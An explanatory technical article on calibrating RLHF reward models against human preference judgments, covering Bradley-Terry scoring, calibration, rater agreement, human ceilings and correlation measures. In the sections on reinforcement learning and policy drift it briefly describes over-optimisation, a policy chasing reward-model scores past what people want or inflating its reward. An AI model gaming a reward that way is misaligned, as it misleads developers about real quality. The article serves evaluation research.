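# Calibrating reward models against human preference judgments

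## What a reward model predicts and what calibration means

A reward model gives an AI output a score meant to represent how much people would prefer it. Developers use these scores when they need far more judgments than people could supply. The best-known use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the basic recipe described in The RLHF Book, an online textbook, developers first train a language model to answer users' questions, then collect human preferences and train a reward model on them, and finally optimise the language model against the reward model's scores. RLHF is now one of several stages that follow a language model's initial training. When a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics, developers can train on the result of that check instead. Reward models matter most for qualities that are hard for a program to check, such as tone and helpfulness.

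A reward model's score is a prediction about people's preferences, so testing it requires asking people what they prefer. Researchers often call this testing "calibration", though the word covers several properties.

### From comparisons to a score

Reward models are usually trained on comparisons, in which a person sees one prompt with two responses and picks the better one. In *Lecture 2* of a course on RLHF, Lambert gives the example of a prompt asking for one sentence on why the sky is blue. One response explains that molecules in the air scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. The other mentions light, "the atmosphere and stuff", and physics. The annotator picks the explanation. The two responses and the human label form a preference pair.

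The modern method goes back to *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), in which Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour and fitted a reward to their choices. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues had crowdworkers talk to a chatbot and choose between two replies at each turn. They left out comparisons where the worker reported only the weakest degree of preference, so their data contain fewer of the near-ties for which 50% would be the right prediction. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They asked labelers to rank four to nine responses at once, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs.

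To get from choices to scores, developers need a rule that links the two. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If the reward model gives response A the score r_A and response B the score r_B, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal scores give a 50% chance that a person prefers A to B. A gap of 1 in A's favour gives about 73%, and a gap of 2 about 88%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other. In Bai and colleagues' work, one point of reward-model score equals about 174 Elo points.

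The reward model is typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. During training it scores both responses in a pair, and the formula turns the difference in scores into a probability for the response the human chose. The penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability. It is 0.31 if the chosen response scores 1 point higher than the other, 0.69 if the scores are equal, and 1.31 if the chosen response scores 1 point lower. Training adjusts the model to lower the average penalty. In statistical terms, this is logistic regression on score differences, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out.

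Lambert calls the Bradley-Terry model a useful approximation and "not a law of nature". It assumes that one number per response is enough to describe preferences, which can be tested. If 73% of people prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C, each pair has a score gap of about 1. A therefore scores about 2 higher than C, and the model predicts that 88% prefer A to C. The model cannot represent a group that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

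Some reward models do not go through this training. A developer can instead prompt a language model to judge which of two responses is better, or to rate a response, and use its answer as the reward in training. This takes less work to set up, but the ratings are not fitted to the Bradley-Terry formula, so there is no reason to expect a gap of 1 between two ratings to mean a 73% chance that people prefer the higher-rated response.

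### Uses of the score

In reinforcement learning, the AI model under training (the policy) writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and the learning algorithm changes the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The policy then maximises

average score − β × (distance from the starting model)

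where the distance is a statistical measure called KL divergence and β sets the strength of the penalty. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to limit over-optimisation, in which the policy pursues the score past the point where it still tracks what people want.

Best-of-N is simpler and leaves the policy unchanged. It samples N responses to a prompt, scores them all and keeps the highest-scoring one. Developers call the procedure rejection sampling when they then train the policy on the responses they kept. Bai and colleagues most often used 16 samples when they collected data this way, and Lambert suggests 10 to 30 or more.

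### Scores for different prompts

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores. If a reward model gives two answers to a cooking question the scores 2 and 1, and two answers to a legal question −3 and −4, it predicts in both cases that 73% of people prefer the higher-scored answer. Adding 10 to both legal scores makes them 7 and 6 but leaves the gap at 1, so the predicted probability, the training penalty and the best-of-N choice stay the same. However, both legal answers now score above the cooking answers instead of below them. Training on same-prompt pairs gives no reason to favour either set of scores.

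*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) writes this as r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x), where x is the prompt, y is the response and c is any function of the prompt alone. Reinforcement learning with the objective above has the same best policy under r and r′, because c(x) adds the same amount whatever the policy writes. But c(x) can distort comparisons across prompts, such as when someone keeps the top 30% of a whole dataset or rejects everything below a fixed threshold.

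One experiment compared otherwise matched reward models trained with and without a term that ties each prompt's average score to its average human rating. It used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses for helpfulness from 0 to 4. On new prompts, the larger model ordered pairs of responses to the same prompt slightly better without the term, with 76.1% correct against 75.3%. But when each model picked the top 30% of all responses, the selection made without the term had a human rating 0.118 points lower. This difference is modest on a scale of 0 to 4, but it had the same direction in all five training runs and at both model sizes. Choosing a reward model by its accuracy within prompts would therefore have meant choosing the one that was worse at selecting responses across prompts.

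Scores do carry some information across prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also tested six published reward models by subtracting from each score the model's average for that prompt, estimated on separate responses. Every model then selected less helpful responses, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The largest drop was in a model trained only on pairs, so such a model can learn useful information about prompts, although its training neither requires nor guarantees this.

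This limitation comes more from the data than from the formula. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) notes that the theory does not require both responses to answer the same prompt, and argues for having annotators compare responses across prompts. Training on absolute ratings also puts the scores for different prompts on a common scale.

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) describes regularly rescaling a reward model's outputs to a mean of zero and a fixed small spread, because reinforcement learning is sensitive to the size of rewards. Rescaling preserves the order of the scores, but a gap of 1 no longer means a 73% chance that a person prefers the higher-scored option. Anyone converting stored rewards to probabilities therefore needs to know whether they were rescaled.

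### Three properties called calibration

Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) note in *Calibrated Preference Learning* that work on RLHF uses "calibration" in several senses. Three properties of a reward model are worth distinguishing.

A reward model orders a pair of responses correctly when it gives the higher score to the one people prefer. Pairwise accuracy is the share of preference pairs that the model orders correctly, regardless of the size of the gap between the two scores.

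Another measure is correlation with human ratings across a whole collection of responses. This can be high even when the reward model misorders the responses to each prompt. Suppose there are three prompts with two responses each, which people rate 9 and 8, 6 and 5, and 3 and 2. If a reward model ranks the three prompts correctly but swaps the two responses within each, its rank correlation with the human ratings is 0.83, but its pairwise accuracy within prompts is zero, so it would be useless for best-of-N.

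Calibration in the strict sense concerns probabilities. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 60% of the days with a 60% forecast. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) formally defines a predictor as calibrated if, for every value v it outputs, the event happens in a fraction v of the cases where it predicts v. For a reward model, the prediction is the Bradley-Terry probability and the event is that a person prefers response A.

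The term "calibrated" is often used much more loosely. *CHARM* (2025) presents a method for "calibrating" reward models that adjusts their scores to agree better with results from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of anonymous chatbots. The method targets each chatbot's overall win rate, and a reward model can match win rates while giving poor probabilities for individual pairs of answers. From here on, we use "calibrated" in the strict sense unless noted otherwise.

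Ordering and strict calibration can diverge widely. In an invented example, a hundred people judge each of five pairs of responses. A "steep" model produces large score gaps, and a "flat" model gives every response the same score.

| Pair | People who prefer A | Steep model: r_A − r_B | Steep model: probability for A | Flat model: probability for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | +5 | 99% | 50% |
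| 2 | 60% | +4 | 98% | 50% |
| 3 | 55% | +4 | 98% | 50% |
| 4 | 30% | −4 | 2% | 50% |
| 5 | 25% | −5 | 1% | 50% |

The steep model favors the majority's choice in all five pairs, so by that standard its accuracy is perfect. But its probabilities for that choice are far too high, at 98% or 99% every time, while the majority averages only 68%. They are that high even in pair 3, where people are close to evenly split.

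The flat model has the opposite fault, because it is calibrated but cannot distinguish one response from another. It gives A a probability of 50% for every pair, and on average 50% of people prefer A across the five pairs, so it meets the definition of calibration exactly. A constant 50% will be calibrated on average for any set of pairs if the tester flips a coin to decide which response to call A. *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (2024) describes a predictor that ignores its input as "perfectly-calibrated but useless". The flat model lacks sharpness, meaning predictions that differ from case to case and so carry information. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) notes a tension between sharpness and calibration, since calibration is harder to achieve with more informative predictions.

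Which fault matters depends on how the reward model is used. Best-of-N uses only the order of scores, so the steep model would do well there. Reinforcement learning depends on the size of the gaps between scores. Dividing all the steep model's scores by six would lower its average probability for the majority's choice to 68% without changing their order, and would have the same effect in the training objective as making β six times larger. A developer can therefore correct a uniform exaggeration by tuning β, but no single value of β will correct a model that exaggerates for only some kinds of response.

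Real reward models are seldom as extreme as these two. Thies and colleagues examined reward models on RewardBench 2, a benchmark where a model has to find the best of four responses, and measured the error in their probabilities using expected calibration error. Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate. The relationship was strong but imperfect, and weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions, so accuracy is some evidence of calibration but does not replace a direct check.

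Bai and colleagues ran that check by grouping response pairs by score gap and comparing the reward model's accuracy in each group with the Bradley-Terry curve. Models trained only on helpfulness data followed the curve very closely, while those trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident. They concluded that the scores could be trusted to predict how often people would prefer a response, provided the responses resembled those in the training data and the scores lay within the tested range. They found significant failures when reinforcement learning pushed towards much higher scores.

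Accuracy, correlation and calibration summarise a reward model's performance on a particular set of cases, usually an ordinary sample of prompts and responses. If one pair in a thousand involves a certain kind of mistake, a reward model can get every such pair wrong and lose only a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy. Best-of-N and reinforcement learning favour high-scoring responses that are rare in an ordinary sample, so agreement measured on that sample may not hold for them.

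## Collecting fresh human judgments, and how far people agree

A validation set for a reward model consists of responses that people have judged and that the model was not trained on. The developer scores these responses with the reward model and compares its scores with the human judgments. Reusing old judgments is cheaper than collecting new ones, but the reward model may have been trained on them, the policy may no longer produce similar responses, and people's tastes may have changed.

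### Prompts and responses

The prompts should resemble those that users send, and none should appear in the training data. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang and colleagues put all of each customer's prompts in either the training set or the test set, so that one person's similar questions could not appear in both.

Public benchmarks are a risky substitute for fresh judgments because their prompts can leak into training data. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists several known overlaps. UltraFeedback, a preference dataset, shares prompts with TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, and WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, shares some with safety evaluations. A reward model could also pick the preferred response from its formatting alone. According to *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025),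 the preferred responses in the mathematics part of RewardBench put the answer in a box, while the rejected ones put it after "# Answer". The benchmark's successor, *RewardBench 2* (2025), uses unseen human prompts, but these can leak too now that they are published.

The responses people judge should come from the current policy. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) shows that a test on a fixed collection of responses measures a different quantity from a test on the model's own responses whenever the two distributions differ. Reinforcement learning is designed to change the model's distribution. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how the policy moves further from the reward model's training responses as training continues. If the reward model cannot represent human preferences exactly, even unlimited preference data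 from the earlier distribution may not lead to the best policy.

Drift does not always ruin a reward model. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a small language model trained on a judge's estimates of whether its answers were correct. The researchers compared those estimates with an answer key for all 25,600 responses in a run. The average reward stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below the true accuracy throughout, so the policy had not found a way to inflate its reward. This check is easy with an answer key, but for tone or helpfulness, people have to judge samples from several points in training.

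It also helps to collect judgments of outputs from both weak and strong policies. *CogEvol* (2026), a project on generating educational web pages, compared its reward with human ratings of 128 pages from a small model and a large one. On a scale from 0 to 1, the reward averaged 0.54 and the human ratings 0.25, a difference that rank correlation does not measure. The 128 pages came from only eight prompts, which is very few for judging how well the result carries over to new prompts. Rare failures need separate, targeted sampling.

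### Raters and their instructions

The person who asked a question is often the best judge of the answer. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their labelers had not written the customers' prompts and could misread what a customer wanted. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) avoided this problem by having 87 people judge answers to their own ChatGPT queries, some written with access to personal memories and some without. On pairs where the user found one answer much better, a language model judge predicted the user's choice 59.6% of the time, and published reward models averaged 58.8%. These automatic evaluators were given the same memories, but chose the personalised answer far more often than the users did.

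Other tasks need expert raters. Wang and colleagues required relevant degrees for science questions and work experience for code. They allowed raters to search the web but banned language-model tools, since a rater who consults a chatbot may report its answer instead of their own preference.

Raters should not see the reward model's scores, which could influence their judgments and inflate their agreement with the model. They also should not know which model wrote each response. *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI-generated graphic design, hid the names of the image generators behind code names. The two responses should appear in random order, so that a rater's habit of choosing the one on the left does not favour one policy.

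Studies should decide how to handle ties before collection starts. Raters who have to pick a side will choose arbitrarily when they are indifferent, while raters who can declare a tie will differ in how readily they do so. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five raters judged 120 pairs, and 63% of their disagreements were between a tie and a decisive vote. When two raters both picked a side, they agreed well. One sensible approach is to offer a tie, record the strength of each preference, and report agreement both with and without ties. Agreement figures are hard to compare across studies with different tie rules. For example, *TaP* (2025) reports agreement of nearly 80% between people on 300 pairs, with ties as a third option.

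Single votes are noisy, which is the main reason to have several raters per item. In the memory study, ten participants judged the same pairs again three days later and favoured the same response 68.0% of the time (73.9% for strong preferences and 58.6% for slight ones). These percentages come from only 75 repeated judgments.

Some of this instability may reflect real changes in people's views. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked 404 people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated six of the comparisons in sessions over up to two weeks. Participants changed their answers 6–20% of the time, and more often when the choice was hard. For the least stable participants, models trained on their choices became less accurate over time. Constant random error would not produce that decline, so some people's views probably did shift.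 Participants in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) also often revised their ratings of a chatbot's answer after acting on it.

Developers should be careful about discarding votes, because doing so can make people seem to agree more than they did. Wang and colleagues collected three to five votes per pair, kept the three that agreed most, and dropped pairs where even those three were far apart. The remaining votes had a weighted kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, of 0.89. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports the same measure for unfiltered votes from two other datasets, with 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2. Filtering can also change the verdicts. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgment of harm on 18.6% of prompts.

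### The human ceiling

If people disagree about a pair, no single prediction can match all of them. The human ceiling is the highest agreement with their judgments that a predictor could reach.

Suppose a share p of people prefer response A to response B. The margin of opinion is d = 2p − 1, which is 0 for an even split and 1 or −1 when everyone agrees. Two randomly chosen raters agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals (1 + d²)/2. A perfect predictor of the majority view matches one new vote with a probability equal to the larger of p and 1 − p, which is (1 + |d|)/2. Averaging over all pairs gives

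agreement = (1 + E[d²])/2

accuracy = (1 + E|d|)/2

where E means the average.

Ouyang and colleagues report that the labelers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, give or take 1.5 points. Rounded to 73%, this agreement rate means E[d²] is 0.46. Since |d| is at most 1, d² is at most |d|, so E|d| is at least 0.46 and the accuracy is at least 73%. The accuracy is exactly 73% if people are unanimous on 46% of the pairs and evenly split on the rest. E|d| is also at most the square root of E[d²], which is 0.68, so the accuracy is at most 84%. It reaches 84% if people split 84 to 16 on every pair.

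InstructGPT's reward model predicted the choices of labelers whose judgments it was trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of labelers left out of its training with 69.6%. Because labelers disagree with each other, no model can predict every choice. The first figure could be close to the highest accuracy possible or about 11 points below it, and we can't tell which from the agreement rate alone. Collecting several votes per pair would narrow the range by showing whether disagreement is concentrated in a few pairs or spread across all of them.

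*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) treats the bottom of this range as a practical upper bound. Three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports and agreed with each other 71.4% of the time, and the paper concludes that its model, at 65.7%, had closed most of the gap to that figure. By the formulas above, a perfect predictor of the majority would score between 71.4% and 83% against a single vote, so the model may have had 6 to 17 points left to gain.

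A different error makes the ceiling too high. Zhu and colleagues had five designers judge each pair of images. The vote was 5–0 on 17.3% of pairs, 4–1 on 36.1% and 3–2 on 46.6%. They describe their ceiling of 74.1% as the accuracy of one designer against the majority of the other four, but their formula counts the designer's own vote as part of the majority. Excluding that vote, and giving half credit when the other four tie, lowers the ceiling to about 60%. Designers who chose at random would score 69% by the original formula. The model that Zhu and colleagues trained on these judgments reached 61.1%, so it was roughly as accurate as a single designer rather than 13 points worse.

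Ceilings also vary by task. In *HREF* (2024), a benchmark for following instructions, one person's agreement with the others averaged 67.0% but ranged from 59.5% to 74.3% across eleven types of task. Ceilings can vary even more with the method used to estimate them. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) found that a classifier with the same error reached anywhere from 38% to 103% of the estimated ceiling, depending on the estimator. A single ceiling figure is therefore weak evidence that a reward model has no room to improve.

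### Noise, raters and sample size

Noise in human ratings also lowers correlations. The reliability of a set of ratings is the share of their variation that reflects real differences between responses instead of rater error. The standard correction is

r_observed = r_true × √(reliability_x × reliability_y)

A trained reward model gives the same response the same score every time, so its reliability in this sense is 1. If the human ratings have a reliability of 0.6, even a perfect reward model would correlate with them at √0.6, or 0.77. An observed correlation of 0.62 would then correspond to a true correlation of 0.80. A prompted judge whose verdicts vary from run to run has a reliability below 1, which lowers the limit further.

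The correction assumes that rater errors are random and unrelated to the reward model's errors. If raters and the reward model both overrate long answers, this shared bias raises their measured agreement, and the correction raises it further. The corrected and uncorrected figures are best reported together.

Averaging several ratings removes some noise. If one rating has reliability R, the average of k ratings has reliability kR/(1 + (k − 1)R). The next table shows how averaging raises the limit on correlation when R is 0.6. It also shows how often a perfect predictor matches a panel's majority vote in the two extreme cases where a pair of raters agrees 73% of the time.

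| Raters per item | Highest correlation | Highest accuracy if every pair splits 84–16 | Highest accuracy if pairs are unanimous or evenly split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.77 | 84% | 73% |
| 3 | 0.90 | 93% | 73% |
| 5 | 0.94 | 97% | 73% |

Adding raters to a panel helps identify which response most people prefer, if there is one. When opinion is evenly divided, chance determines the panel's majority, however large the panel.

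The number of items determines the precision of the overall figure. These are approximate 95% confidence intervals:

| Items | Observed correlation of 0.60 | Observed accuracy of 73% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.46 to 0.71 | 64% to 82% |
| 400 | 0.53 to 0.66 | 69% to 77% |
| 1,600 | 0.57 to 0.63 | 71% to 75% |

With 100 items, a developer could not tell a mediocre reward model from a good one. Quadrupling the number of items halves the width of the confidence interval, provided the items are independent. Pairs from the same prompt are not independent, so the 36 pairs from one InstructGPT ranking carry much less information than pairs from 36 separate prompts. A developer can allow for this by resampling whole prompts when calculating the interval.

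With a fixed budget, a developer has to choose between rating more items and collecting more ratings per item. Suppose the true correlation is 0.8, one rating has a reliability of 0.6, and the developer can afford 1,200 ratings. One rating on each of 1,200 responses gives a corrected correlation accurate to about ±0.045, and three ratings on each of 400 gives about ±0.05. The single ratings are slightly more precise, but only if the developer already knows their reliability. Otherwise, several people need to rate at least part of the set so that it can be estimated. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) makes a stronger case for extra raters. It found that results look less statistically significant once the analysis allows for differences between raters, and that collecting more ratings per item is an efficient remedy when the measure compares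 whole distributions of answers.

### How contested items distort the overall score

Even a precise overall score can mislead when some items are clear and others contested. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues examined this in *Beyond Correlation* (2024), using datasets in which several people had labelled each item. One was MNLI, where five people decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The researchers asked Claude 3 Sonnet for 20 verdicts on each item, took the most common one, and grouped the items by how far the human labels agreed. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance.

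| MNLI items | Share of items | Agreement between people | Agreement of the judge with the human majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five people agree | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four of five agree | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Three or fewer agree | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

Overall, the judge appears to match the human majority slightly more often than people match each other. This advantage comes entirely from the contested items. On the clear ones, the judge matches the majority much less often than people match each other.

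Part of the explanation is that the human column compares individual votes, while the judge's column compares one majority with another, after averaging has removed noise from both. Elangovan and colleagues showed this effect with a simulated labeller that answered at random. When two people disagree on a yes-or-no question, a random third answer always matches one of them, so it cannot agree less than they did. With enough contested items, the random labeller seemed to agree with people more than they agreed with each other.

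Human agreement on unanimous items is 1.00 by definition, but a sixth person would not always have agreed with the first five. The gap between 1.00 and the judge's 0.83 therefore overstates the judge's shortfall. Still, the judge contradicted all five people on 11% of these items, which is hard to explain by noise in the human judgments.

Their evidence on chatbot preferences is more limited. For answers from Claude v1 and GPT-3.5, a GPT-4 judge matched the human majority on 76% of 21 contested items but only 57% of 14 unanimous ones. For two other pairs of chatbots, it did better on the unanimous items. These samples are too small to establish a pattern, and *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) found that a language-model judge's accuracy rose with agreement among its five human raters. Either way, the overall score is distorted, because it depends on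 the proportion of contested items.

When raters disagree, the choice of human rating used for comparison can change which model judge looks best. In a dataset of rated news summaries, Elangovan and colleagues examined the items on which raters disagreed most about relevance. Mistral Large had a higher rank correlation than Sonnet with the median human rating (0.42 versus 0.36), but Sonnet had the higher correlation with a single rater (0.22 versus 0.19).

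They recommend reporting results separately by level of human agreement, using more than one kind of measure, and plotting the human and machine labels side by side. For subjective tasks, they also propose a measure that does not need a single correct label. It groups items by their most common human verdict, pools the votes in each group, and compares the human and machine distributions using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when they match. Because it pools votes, the measure can miss a serious error on a few items, so it works best alongside results for the items on which people agreed unanimously.

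It also helps to compare judges and people against a similar reference. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), an automatic judge of images had a weighted kappa of 0.73 with the consensus of four people, while pairs of people averaged 0.53. This favors the judge, because it was compared with a consensus and each person was compared with one other person. The judge's lead is smaller in the paper's fairer comparison, where it correlates at 0.70 with the average of all four people and each person correlates at 0.59 to 0.66 with the average of the other three.

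### The majority verdict or the split of opinion

A developer can test a reward model against the majority's choice on each pair or against the share of people who chose each response. The majority's choice is a reasonable target for best-of-N, which has to return one response, when the aim is to please most users. Testing whether the model's probabilities are calibrated requires the shares. If 60% of people prefer A on every pair, a reward model that predicts 60% is calibrated, but it would look badly underconfident against majority labels because A wins every time.

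The majority verdict is also a poor summary when disagreement reflects taste. Zhang and colleagues found that raters diverged on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, not counting cases with only ties or slight preferences. They examined samples of these pairs and attributed most of the disagreement to matters such as length, format and ambiguous requests. For example, when a prompt asked the chatbot to pretend to be a database server, one response described the server and the other imitated its command line, both fair readings of the request. Errors in a response contributed to the disagreement in 14% of the MultiPref cases and 24% of the HelpSteer2 cases.

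Standard reward models largely fail to capture disagreement among raters. Zhang and colleagues trained one to predict ratings on a five-point scale. The average gap between its scores for two responses was 1.57 points on pairs where no rater opposed the majority's choice, and 1.34 on pairs where raters had strong preferences in opposite directions. A policy trained on such scores gets almost as much reward for a response that only one side prefers as for one that everyone prefers. Their alternative model predicts a distribution of scores for each response, and was better at telling contested pairs from agreed ones.

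Averaging is easier to defend if people share a weak common preference and differ mainly through noise. Zhu and colleagues argue that this is true of graphic design, and that their designers were not divided into factions, because the majority votes rarely formed cycles in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. But the rarity of cycles doesn't rule out factions, since three designers with the same consistent taste would outvote the other two every time and produce no cycles.

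Storing every vote keeps both targets available. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) released Community Alignment, a multilingual preference dataset in which several people judge the same prompts and explain their choices. But a small panel gives only a rough estimate of how opinion divides on any one pair. If the public is evenly divided, five raters will vote 4–1 or 5–0 more than a third of the time. Comparing predicted probabilities with vote shares is therefore safer over large groups of pairs than one pair at a time.

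## Measuring agreement by accuracy and correlation

Several statistics can measure how well a reward model's scores agree with people's judgments of the same responses. The choice matters because, on the same data, one statistic can be perfect while another is no better than chance. In the invented example below, four chatbots each answer two prompts. People rate the eight responses from 0 to 10, and a reward model scores them.

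| Response | Prompt | Chatbot | Human rating | Reward-model score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | W | 1 | −2 |
| B | 1 | Y | 2 | 0 |
| C | 1 | X | 3 | −3 |
| D | 1 | Z | 4 | −1 |
| E | 2 | X | 6 | 3 |
| F | 2 | W | 7 | 1 |
| G | 2 | Z | 8 | 4 |
| H | 2 | Y | 9 | 2 |

### Five measures

For now, treat the eight responses as a single list, as if they all answered the same prompt.

Pairwise accuracy, the simplest measure, is the share of response pairs in which the reward model gives the higher score to the higher-rated response. Eight responses make 28 pairs, and the model orders 22 of them correctly, or 79%. Every pair counts equally, whether the ratings are far apart, as with A and H (1 and 9), or close, as with A and B (1 and 2).

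Pearson's r measures how closely the ratings and scores follow a straight line. If h is a human rating, s is a score, and h̄ and s̄ are their averages, then

r = Σ(h − h̄)(s − s̄) / √(Σ(h − h̄)² × Σ(s − s̄)²)

Here the top of the fraction is 40 and the two sums below it are 60 and 42, so r is 40/√(60 × 42) = 40/√2520, or 0.80. Adding 5 to every score or doubling every score would not change r, so r cannot show that a reward is consistently too high, as CogEvol's was.

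Pearson's r is also sensitive to extreme values. If G's score were 20 instead of 4, the order of the scores would not change, but r would fall to 0.58. An extreme value can raise r too. In an example from *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023), adding one point far from the others raises r from 0.94 to 0.99.

Spearman's rho is Pearson's r calculated on ranks instead of the original numbers. When there are no ties, it simplifies to

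ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of responses and d is the difference between a response's two ranks. In the example, Σd² is 20 and n is 8, so rho is 0.76. Changing G's score to 20 has no effect on it. In another of Deutsch and colleagues' examples, scores that rise with the human ratings along a curve have a rho of 1 but an r of only 0.71.

Kendall's tau goes back to pairs. With C pairs in the same order in both lists and D pairs in opposite orders, and no ties,

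τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

This gives (22 − 6)/28, or 0.57. Without ties, tau is always twice the accuracy minus 1, so a tau of 0.57 and an accuracy of 79% are the same result on different scales. Tau is well below rho on these data, so comparing one reward model's tau with another's rho would be misleading.

Cohen's kappa is for verdicts in categories, such as "good" and "not good". It corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

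κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a response counts as good if its human rating is at least 7, or, for the reward model, if its score is at least 2. F, G and H are then good by human rating, and E, G and H are good by reward model score, so the two labels match on six of the eight responses, or 75%. Each method labels three-eighths of the responses good, so independent labels with the same rates would match (3/8)² + (5/8)² of the time, or 53%. Kappa is therefore (0.75 − 0.53) / (1 − 0.53), or 0.47.

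The correction matters most when one verdict is much more common than the other. If people find 95% of responses acceptable, a reward model that accepts everything agrees with them 95% of the time, but its kappa is zero. But kappa depends on the cut-offs the developer chooses. With cut-offs of 5 for the ratings and 1 for the scores, people and the reward model both approve exactly E, F, G and H, and kappa rises to 1. Kappa is also unaffected by the order of responses within a category.

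### Ties

Ties are common in real data because raters often give two responses the same rating, and language models prompted to judge tend to use only a few distinct scores. Versions of Kendall's tau differ in how they treat ties, and Deutsch and colleagues show how much the choice of version can matter when testing automatic measures of translation quality.

In their smallest example, people give six translations the ratings 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One automatic metric scores them 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, so it reproduces every tie but swaps the best two. Another scores them 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so it ranks the best two correctly but gives different scores to the four that people rated equally. In the formulas below, T_h is the number of pairs tied only in the human ratings, T_m the number tied only in the metric's scores, and T_hm the number tied in both.

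| Measure | Formula | Metric that swaps the best two | Metric that invents differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tau-a | (C − D) / all pairs | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Tau-b | (C − D) / √((C + D + T_h)(C + D + T_m)) | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Version from a 2010 translation workshop | (C − D − T_m) / (C + D + T_m) | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Accuracy with credit for ties | (C + T_hm) / all pairs | 0.93 | 0.60 |

The metric that swaps the best two gets one of 15 pairs wrong, and the other gets six wrong. Only the last measure clearly reflects this difference. The 2010 version ignores every pair that people rated as tied, so it doesn't penalize a metric for scoring the two items differently.

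The effect on real rankings can be large. In the English–German data from a 2022 translation workshop, people gave equal ratings to 53% of the pairs of translations of the same sentence. MaTESe, a metric that tied 72% of all the pairs, ranked first out of 16 by tau-b and fourteenth by the 2010 version. It ranked first partly because tau-b is undefined when a metric gives every translation of a sentence the same score, and researchers usually leave such sentences out of the average. MaTESe's average therefore covered 773 sentences, while the average for a rival called Metric-X covered 1,133. Metric-X did better than MaTESe on the same 773 sentences.

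Deutsch and colleagues recommend accuracy with credit for correctly predicted ties. This measure would unfairly penalize the scores of a typical trained reward model, which have many decimal places and almost never tie exactly. They therefore treat two scores as tied if they differ by less than a threshold, and search for the threshold that gives the highest accuracy. For COMET-22, a metric with scores mostly between 0 and 1, the best threshold was 0.11. Choosing the threshold on separate data is safer, since choosing it on the test set will overstate the model's accuracy.

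With this measure, the natural baseline depends on how many pairs people scored as ties and is no longer 50%. On the English–German data, a metric that gives every translation the same score would achieve 53.4% accuracy, while the most accurate metric, Metric-X, achieved 60.5%.

### Within prompts, across prompts and between chatbots

In the opening example, the correlation between ratings and scores changes completely with the level at which it is calculated.

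| Level | Pearson's r | Spearman's rho |
|---|---|---|
| All eight responses pooled | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Responses to the same prompt | 0 | 0 |
| Average for each chatbot | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The pooled correlation is high because both the reward model and people rate every response to prompt 2 above every response to prompt 1. Of the 28 pairs, 16 compare responses to different prompts, and the model orders all of these correctly. Within each prompt, however, it orders only three of the six pairs correctly, which is no better than guessing.

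The chatbots' average human ratings are 4, 4.5, 5.5 and 6, and their average reward model scores are −0.5, 0, 1 and 1.5. These averages correlate perfectly because the errors on the two prompts cancel out. This example is contrived, but averaging over many prompts usually removes much of the error, unless the reward model consistently scores a particular chatbot too high.

Best-of-N depends on agreement within prompts. In the example, best-of-4 selects B for the first prompt and G for the second, and their average human rating is 5. Choosing at random would also give an average of 5, while always choosing the response with the highest human rating would give 6.5.

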